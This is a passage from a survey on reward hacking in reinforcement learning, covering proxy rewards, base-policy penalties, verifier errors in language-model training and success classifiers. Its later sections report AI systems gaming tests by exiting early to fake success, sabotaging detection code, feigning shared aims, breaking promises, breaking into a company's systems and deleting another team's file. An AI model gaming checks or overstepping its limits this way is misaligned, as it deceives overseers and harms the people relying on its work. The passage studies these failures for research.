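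The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of visits:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Think of each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Policies with equal returns then lie on parallel planes. A second reward that ranks policies differently has planes at another angle (or the same planes in the opposite order), so some small change of policy goes up under one reward and down under the other. Looking only at policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because they also fill a region with some volume. A finite list of policies is different: there, a designer can always find some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

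This theorem gives only limited support to the argument against written rewards. It covers any imperfect proxy in a finite environment, including a reward inferred from demonstrations, so it gives no special reason to distrust a reward written by hand. It also concerns only what could happen, since two rewards count as hackable even if they disagree only about behaviour that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, and they stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking.

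### More capable agents, sudden drops

How often training reaches such a conflict has to be measured. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on a "true" reward that the agents had never received. They varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of the neural networks, which differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

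| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost too small | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
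| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

The clearest example is a car that must merge onto a highway, where the reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks merged the car and slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. Suppose that merging brings the car and ten highway cars to 25 m/s, so the average is 25 m/s. If the car stays on the ramp and the other ten drive at 30 m/s, the average over all eleven is 27.3 m/s. The reward is higher even though the passenger on the ramp never arrives.

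Proxies with the wrong weights did less damage than proxies that chose the wrong quantities. The true reward fell for only one of the four proxies that measured the right quantities with the wrong weights, compared with four of the five that omitted a quantity or measured a different one. Nine proxies are weak evidence, but they suggest that retuning the weights, which designers of walking rewards spend much of their time doing, may not address the worst errors.

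Two of the five falls in true reward are also open to interpretation. In the pandemic task, the larger networks imposed restrictions before infections were visible, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included a penalty for the political damage of acting early. In the diabetes task, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and the safer treatment was more expensive. Whether that is reward hacking depends on whether the patient cares more about money or health.

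In Riverraid, larger networks trained to survive while shooting as little as possible also scored more points, because they flew better and lived longer, though some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level. Longer training, like larger network size, could cause problems. With the proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, it first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

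So training finds the conflicts often enough to matter, though not always, and it may find them only once the agent is capable enough. These experiments are several years old and used small networks. Pan and colleagues' trusted policy for the merging task had a single hidden layer of four units. Today's language models add the possibility of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will be rewarded and acts on that.

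A designer may get little warning of reward hacking. In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when the agent was hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task.

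### Defining hacking by a base policy

By Skalse and colleagues' definition almost every proxy is hackable, so the definition does not separate a sensible proxy from a hopeless one. It also sets no level of performance below which hacking has occurred. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address both problems with a base policy, an existing policy that serves as a reference point. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the objective in the kind of behaviour they have in mind. A reward therefore counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

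$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0$$

Here $\tilde R$ is the proxy reward, with mean $\tilde m$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma$ under the base policy, and $R$ is the true reward, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the same policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy.

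Average speed passes the test for traffic, because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. The correlation fails when a car parks on a ramp indefinitely, but people hardly ever do that, so their driving provides almost no evidence about the proxy in that case. The CoastRunners score would probably pass too, with human players as the base policy, since a player who gets further along the course has more targets to hit.

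Under this definition, a policy is hacking only if it does worse than the base policy, so when the base policy is weak, bad behavior may not count as hacking. For example, the only base policy available for a humanoid might be an untrained one that falls over immediately. A policy that dives at the finish line does no worse, so it isn't hacking by this definition, even though no designer would accept it.

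### Penalties for leaving the base policy

A designer who has a good base policy can subtract a penalty from the reward when the new policy departs from it. The usual penalty in language-model training measures how far the two policies' action probabilities differ in each state the new policy reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend instead comparing the states, or state-action pairs, that the two policies visit over time.

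Their diabetes example shows the difference. They used the same simulator as Pan and colleagues but swapped the roles, with patient health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision looks much like the base policy when decisions are compared one at a time. But the agent decides every five minutes, and the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states the two policies visit reveals this, because the base policy rarely lets glucose get there.

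Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a broad class of penalties on action distributions cannot guarantee safety: for each of them, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalised proxy and still ends below the base policy. For visited states they did obtain a guarantee. Write $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ for the policy's gains over the base policy, each in units of the standard deviation under the base policy. Then

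$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the new policy's visits to the base policy's for each state and action, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. A value of 1 means that the new policy visits the states and actions it encounters twice as often, on average, as the base policy does.

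Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy return has risen by 0.9. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true return must have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.38, so the true return may have fallen. There is no guarantee if the policy enters a situation that the base policy never visits, because the ratio is then infinite.

The more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If the new policy visits a situation 1,000 times as often as the base policy does, the ratio is 1,000, but its natural logarithm is only about 7. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages unfamiliar situations much more strongly.

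Nobody can count visits directly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the ratio from its output. This resembles AMP, except that the base policy replaces the recordings. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, where higher is better, and shows the best version of each penalty.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
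|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended well below its base policy. Penalties on actions prevented this collapse but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. Penalties on visits improved on the base policy in all four tasks, and in traffic and diabetes they closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and one trained on the true reward. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true return. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

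Another experiment trained a language model with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. When a whole response counts as one action, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. The true reward rose from 16.37 for the base model to 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty. The penalties differed more in reliability. When another language model compared the trained models' responses with the base model's, the five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons, while the worst of the five KL runs won 12%.

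### Training against the worst case

The right penalty depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which the designer doesn't know exactly. Many different true rewards are also consistent with any given correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prepare for the worst of them. They assume a value of $r$ and consider every reward that has this correlation with the proxy under the base policy. For the current policy, they work out which of these rewards would give the lowest return, and then they adjust the policy to raise that lowest return. In the units used above, the quantity to maximise is

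$$r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

It is also a lower bound on the true gain. When $r$ is 0.8, the proxy gain is 0.9 and $\chi^2$ is 1, it guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46, compared with 0.38 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. The bound is tighter because it subtracts the squared proxy gain from $\chi^2$, which accounts for the change in visits needed to raise the proxy at all.

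In the traffic task, the worst-case return was −268 for Liu and colleagues' method and about −19,600 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. A large gap is expected because Liu and colleagues trained for exactly this measure. On the true reward, their main method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the pandemic and diabetes tasks but worse in traffic (−750 against −666), on the tomato grid (8.24 against 9.10) and with the language model. In Liu and colleagues' pandemic runs, Laidlaw and colleagues' method scored below the base policy (−12.84 against −12.01).

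A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. It then produces the weights of the worst-case reward, which a designer can use to identify weak points. In the pandemic task, this variant had the best true return of the methods, at −9.90. Its worst-case advantage shrank when the true reward included features that the designer had left out, and such omissions are a large part of the original problem.

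Performance depends heavily on the assumed correlation $r$. On the tomato grid, the main method reached a true return of 8.24 with $r$ set to 0.4, but only 0.13 with $r$ at 0.1 and 0.16 with $r$ at 0.7, compared with 5.96 for the base policy. Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by the worst-case return, which does not require knowing the true reward, and they suggest starting with a moderate value.

### Where the base policy comes from

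Both methods need a base policy worth staying close to, and in practice that policy often comes from demonstrations. In four of Laidlaw and colleagues' five environments, the base policy had learned to imitate recorded behaviour. They trained three of these policies themselves, using recordings from a standard model of human driving, a tuned insulin controller, and a mixture of hand-designed and real government responses to the pandemic. The fourth was a language model from earlier work that had been trained on example responses. For the fifth environment, the tomato grid, they trained a policy on the true reward and then made a tenth of its actions random, which a designer who has only a proxy cannot do.

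The remedy is therefore weakest when there are no demonstrations. If a humanoid's base policy falls over within a second, it has never visited the states of a steady walk. A penalty for visiting states that the base policy doesn't reach then discourages walking as strongly as it discourages any exploit of the reward, and the guarantee covers only policies that fall much as the base policy does.

One partial substitute is an engineer's ordinary controller, which can serve as the demonstrator if one exists for the task, as with the insulin controller. Another may be a trusted policy like those Pan and colleagues used only to detect bad policies. These were small or medium-sized networks that showed no obvious hacking and whose performance a person had judged acceptable. A designer could also use one as a base policy, but somebody would still have to judge whether its behaviour was acceptable,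 so the supervision would no longer come from the written reward alone.

One objection to this argument is that demonstrations can mislead too. A policy that imitates a driver who follows too closely will also follow too closely, and a penalty for leaving the base policy helps preserve the habit. The pandemic results are consistent with this objection, since staying close to imitated government policies achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. However, the experiment does not separate the flaws of those policies from other causes. Rewards based on recordings can also be gamed, as when *DeepMimic* characters mimed their motions while lying down.

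The two kinds of error can differ greatly in size, however. In the diabetes task, the policy that imitated the insulin controller scored about 29,000 points below one trained on the true reward, while the policy trained on the proxy without a penalty scored about 556,000 below it. This gap is probably larger than usual, because Laidlaw and colleagues picked environments already known for reward hacking and tuned the training to make sure it occurred. A demonstrator's bad habits are also visible in the recording before training begins, whereas the boat's circling appeared only after training.

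## Automatic checks of results in language-model training

A program can check the results of some tasks, such as whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. For these tasks, a designer can replace the weighted formula with a verifier, a program that gives a reward of 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists it as one of the three main methods for improving a language model that has already learned to predict text, along with training on example responses and training on human preferences. Essays and advice have no such check, so developers use other signals, such as grades from another model or the model's own confidence.

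A verifier has no weights to tune, and it gives no reward for partial progress, so an agent can't accumulate reward by repeating intermediate steps. But the verifier can still accept a wrong answer, and training then reinforces that answer as strongly as a correct one.

### Learning from a group of answers

In RLVR, the policy is the language model. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word), a trajectory is a complete answer, and the reward comes only at the end. *DeepMimic* compared each action's return with a second network's prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for language models, compares several answers to the same question instead, so it doesn't need that second network.

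Suppose the question is 3/4 − 1/4 and the model samples four answers: "1/2", "0.5", "1/4" and "2". The verifier marks each one, and the algorithm computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. An accurate verifier gives 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers score +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes every token in a positively scored answer more likely and every token in a negatively scored one less likely, in proportion to the score.

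The table shows what happens to the same four answers if the verifier makes a mistake.

| Answer | Accurate verifier | Verifier that rejects "0.5" | Verifier that accepts "1/4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (right) | +1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 0.5 (right) | +1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 1/4 (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 2 (wrong) | −1 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

All the tokens in an answer share its score, so if a model reaches the right result through bad reasoning, training reinforces the bad reasoning too. If all four answers pass or all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RLVR therefore needs a model that already gets some of the answers right.

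### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the best-known demonstration of the method. It trained its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with GRPO to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, using no worked solutions in this stage. DeepSeek rewarded the model for final answers that matched a known result or code that passed its tests, and separately for putting its reasoning between the required markers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its answers grew longer and it went back over its own steps more often.

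It also mixed languages and was hard to read because the reward, as with the walkers, depended only on success, not on how it was achieved. DeepSeek first trained R1, its main model, on several thousand example solutions, partly to fix these problems.

R1-Zero learned "without demonstrations" only in a narrow sense. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human text, which is behaviour cloning on a very large scale. The text includes textbooks, solved exercises and discussions in which people notice and correct mistakes. Training on it gives the model the starting competence that the untrained humanoid lacked. If every question were equally hard, a model with a success rate of 15.6% would produce at least one right answer in about half of all groups of four answers. A network with random weights would practically never produce one, so RLVR would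 have nothing to reinforce.

### False passes and false failures

A verifier usually checks less than the designer wants. Tests cover only some inputs, and an answer checker does not check the reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model must work out a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR systematically stopped looking for rules and listed the label of each example instead. If 2, 4 and 10 are labelled "yes" and 3 and 7 are labelled "no", the designer wants a rule such as "even numbers", but a verifier that checks only those five labels also accepts the list "2, 4, 10".

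Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when such false passes take over. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, the probability of a right answer is $p(1-q)$. Suppose training raises $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8 while $q$ grows from 0.3 to 0.5. The average reward has gone up by a third, but the probability of a right answer has slipped from 0.42 to 0.40. In general, correctness falls whenever

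$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards false passes, and the right side is the correctness gained from passing more often.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the three kinds of answer are related inside the model. Write $g$, $h$ and $n$ for the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make right answers, false passes and rejected answers more likely. Under an idealised form of training with exact, tiny steps, the share of false passes grows exactly when

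$$(h - g)^{\top}(g - n) + q\,\lVert h - g\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term can't be negative, and if the directions stay the same, it grows as false passes become more common, because they make up more of what training reinforces. The first term is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour false passes over right answers. For example, learning to read a test file closely may help a model write correct code, but help it even more to write code that just returns the expected outputs. The first term can also be negative and hold false passes back.

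The outcome of training can therefore depend on how many of the accepted answers are wrong at the start. In small simulated problems, reward and correctness both improved when 10% were wrong. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

A developer who looks only at the training record won't notice that a verifier is accepting wrong answers. Suppose two tasks have the same prompts and the same verifier, but every accepted answer is right in one task and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same marks in both, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves the same record. Moya and colleagues proved that any alarm based on that record goes off equally often in both cases. Penalties for leaving a base policy don't solve this problem. Laidlaw and colleagues could guarantee an improvement only because they assumed that the training reward had a known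 correlation with the true reward, which is information about correctness from outside the record. The proof treats every accepted answer as possibly wrong. A person who reads the answers can usually tell that some are right, but that person is then supplying a second check.

Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit and use it to correct the training. Their method finds the change that would make the audited false passes less likely, then removes the part that would alter how fast the acceptance rate grows. Because every accepted answer is either right or wrong, making the wrong ones less likely without affecting acceptance makes the right ones more likely.

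The researchers tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% when a quarter of them were. The researchers had set up this failure deliberately and had first trained the model on a mixture in which 30% of the answers were wrong but passed the verifier, so the size of the collapse isn't typical. The small loss from auditing only a quarter of the accepted answers is more encouraging, since audits cost money.

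False failures instead train the model away from right answers. In the table, the verifier that rejects "0.5" makes that right answer less likely and almost doubles the boost for "1/2". This does little harm if the model only learns to write fractions, but more if the verifier rejects an unusual method that would have worked on harder problems, because the model then learns to avoid it. On a hard question where only one answer in the group is right, rejecting that answer means the model learns nothing from the group. Moya and colleagues left false failures out of their main analysis, but they note that once a verifier makes them, a drop in false passes no longer guarantees more right answers, because right answers that the verifier rejects may be becoming rarer at the same time.

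### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

A model that learns to fool a test suite may also learn other behavior. Anthropic examined this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. One trick was to end the program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests never ran. They then trained the model on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, choosing ones where these tricks worked.

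The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores worsened on tests of quite different behaviour. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a project to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. After ordinary safety training in a chat format, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

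One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model then cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The spread from cheating to other misbehaviour evidently depended on how training presented the cheating, not only on how often the model cheated.

Although this was a production environment, the behavior did not arise there by accident, because the researchers had supplied the knowledge of the tricks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the design on open models, including a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo, and reproduced part of the effect. The most flagrant examples came from models whose prompts described the tricks, but some of the models trained on documents misbehaved more often overall.

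### Reward-seeking is a different thing

The racing boat in CoastRunners gamed its score without having a concept of one. Language models, however, can reason about how they will be graded and act on that, which is called reward-seeking. Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, complains of "too many conversations" in which people confuse reward-seeking with reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) writes that reward-seeking depends on how a model reasons, while reward hacking depends on whether the designer intended its actions.

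Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately or together. Suppose a coding model could rig its tests. If it considers rigging them, suspects that a grader would notice and solves the task honestly, it is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. If it decides that rigging would earn more reward and does it, it is both. If it solves the task without thinking about grading, it is neither. The boat is an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking.

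An honest model and one that behaves well because it suspects a grader are indistinguishable by their behaviour under supervision. The difference matters once the second model concludes that nobody is checking, or that the check is easy to fool. Meinke cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, while taking a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that break-in, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. The incident fits that explanation, but a model that had merely learned never to give up might have done the same.

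### Measuring it by changing what the model believes

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, proposes a more direct test of reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers changed those beliefs by training the model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks that presented a claim about the grader as true. Putting the claim in the prompt would not have been reliable, because a capable model may disbelieve it or recognise it as a test.

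They trained two copies of each model on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. In the notation of the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the result is

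$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is the feature, here the list comprehension, $G$ is what the grader prefers and $D$ what the other party prefers. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with users has a negative gap. The opposition is important. Had the documents mentioned only the grader, the model might have concluded that users liked comprehensions too.

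Højmark and colleagues applied this to several stages of a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model's behavior favored the grader more as training went on, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

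In a second, higher-stakes experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then the task turned out to be impossible without it.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

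The 87% is close to the late model's rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. The belief that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word, even though the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

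The researchers also checked the measure on models whose leanings they knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which Redwood had expected because the model had developed only a weak tendency to cheat. These results suggest that the measure tracks real leanings, but the o3 result comes from one training run, at stages before any safety training.

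### A failed replication and a theory of what spreads

In December 2026 a participant in an AI safety course repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after RLVR. vigji (2026) reports in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the effect did not appear.

Differences between the two set-ups could explain this. Højmark and colleagues followed a company's frontier model through a run that aimed only at capability. Olmo 3 was trained on example responses and then on preferences before RLVR, and these stages may have determined whom it tries to please. RLVR did make Olmo 3 more alert to tests. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter version mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation. RLVR may therefore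 make a model better at noticing tests without making it more deferential to the grader. Whatever the explanation, the Olmo result counts against Meinke's view that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently", at least for models trained on this scale.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a possible reason for such differences. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures which pressures in training make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking.

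As an invented example, suppose a developer has a budget of 10,000 practice runs. If the runs are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 environments, it has 10. The habit of asking what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000 runs either way, so more variety weakens the competing tricks without weakening the habit. *Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking reasoning was at the start, the more variety it needed to prevail. On logarithmic scales, the boundary between success and failure was almost a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplied the necessary variety by about the same factor.

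Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several training pipelines and models and found that it described the changes in traits correctly. Those tests support the framework as an account of what spreads, but they don't establish that task variety explains the difference between o3 and Olmo 3. Training Olmo on the same budget with more and fewer kinds of task would test that fairly directly.

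### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by an AI security company, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, calculated as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says the test covers 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. For example, one agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

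| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's home page, the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash from Faisal, and those for Claude and Grok from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates among the 20 models, and the two companies' newest models cheat far less than most of their rivals. Google's newer models also cheat much less than Gemini 3.8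 Flash, although the three may differ in size and purpose as well as age.

These large differences show that training on automatic checks does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. However, an average over 25 scenarios hides how the cheating is spread across them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. A low rate also doesn't show whether a model is trying to do the task properly or is seeking reward and expects to get caught if it cheats.

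The rate of cheating also depends on the situation. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among those that saw an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

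## Goal states and examples of success

A test suite can check code, but it is hard to write a program that decides from a camera image whether a cloth is lying smoothly over a box. A person can easily recognise the finished state and photograph it. The photograph shows the agent the desired result, but not how to reach it. An engineer can use such examples to train a classifier whose output serves as the reward, or can give a target state to a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the target as input and tries to reach it.

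### Classifiers that recognise success

In the simplest version, the designer collects pictures of finished and unfinished states and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability of success. A state rated at 1% gives a reward of −4.6, and one rated at 95% gives −0.05.

The classifier can be wrong about states unlike any in its training data, and the agent visits such states. Suppose a robot arm has to push a mug onto a coaster, and in every picture of success the mug hides the coaster. The classifier may have learned only that the coaster should be out of sight. The robot can then earn almost the full reward by holding its arm between the camera and the coaster.

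*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem by retraining the classifier as the agent learned. Its method, VICE, uses the agent's recent states as examples of failure. If the agent reaches a state that the classifier wrongly labels a success, that state soon appears among the failures and its reward drops.

An obvious worry is that the agent's real successes also end up among the failures. VICE allows for this by giving the classifier a special form:

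$$D(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

Here $D$ is the estimated probability that a state and action come from the examples of success rather than from the agent, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability of taking that action, and $p$ is the part the network learns. The reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $\log p - \log \pi$. Once the agent's behaviour matches the examples, the classifier's best output is $D = 0.5$. The formula gives that value when $p$ equals $\pi$, so $p$ can stay high for successful states.

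In one test with 500 examples of success, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a point 3 metres away. A fixed classifier, trained to separate these examples from the states of a random policy, left the ant 2.7 or 3.9 metres from the target on average, depending on the version of the reward. With VICE, it finished about 0.6 metres away in both versions. VICE also did better than a true success signal of 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere, which left the ant 1.0 or 1.6 metres away. This is probably because the output of VICE's classifier rises gradually as the ant approaches, whereas the true signal is sparse. The distances are averages over five runs, which varied a lot.

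VICE needed many examples of success, including 10,000 success states for a simulated arm that pushed a cylinder. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced this to 80 pictures per task on a real robot arm by asking a person for help during training. At regular intervals, the program picked the unlabelled state with the highest estimated probability of success and asked the person whether the task had been completed in it. This worked better than the usual approach of asking about the states the classifier is least sure of. A reward-maximising agent exploits false positives, which are found among the high-scoring states.

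| Task | Fixed classifier | Person's answers only | Agent's states as failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Each figure is a success rate over ten trials. The two additions complement each other because the agent's own states supply many examples of failure, while the person's answers supply examples of success that look different from the original 80 pictures. The person answered only 25 to 75 questions per task, fewer than one for every 200 steps of practice, and training took 90 minutes to four hours.

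The shelf had several empty slots, and the robot usually chose the nearest one. A single target picture would have sent it to the same slot every time. The robot also needed pictures for the cloth task. When Singh and colleagues instead rewarded it for moving its gripper to the right place, it moved there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth.

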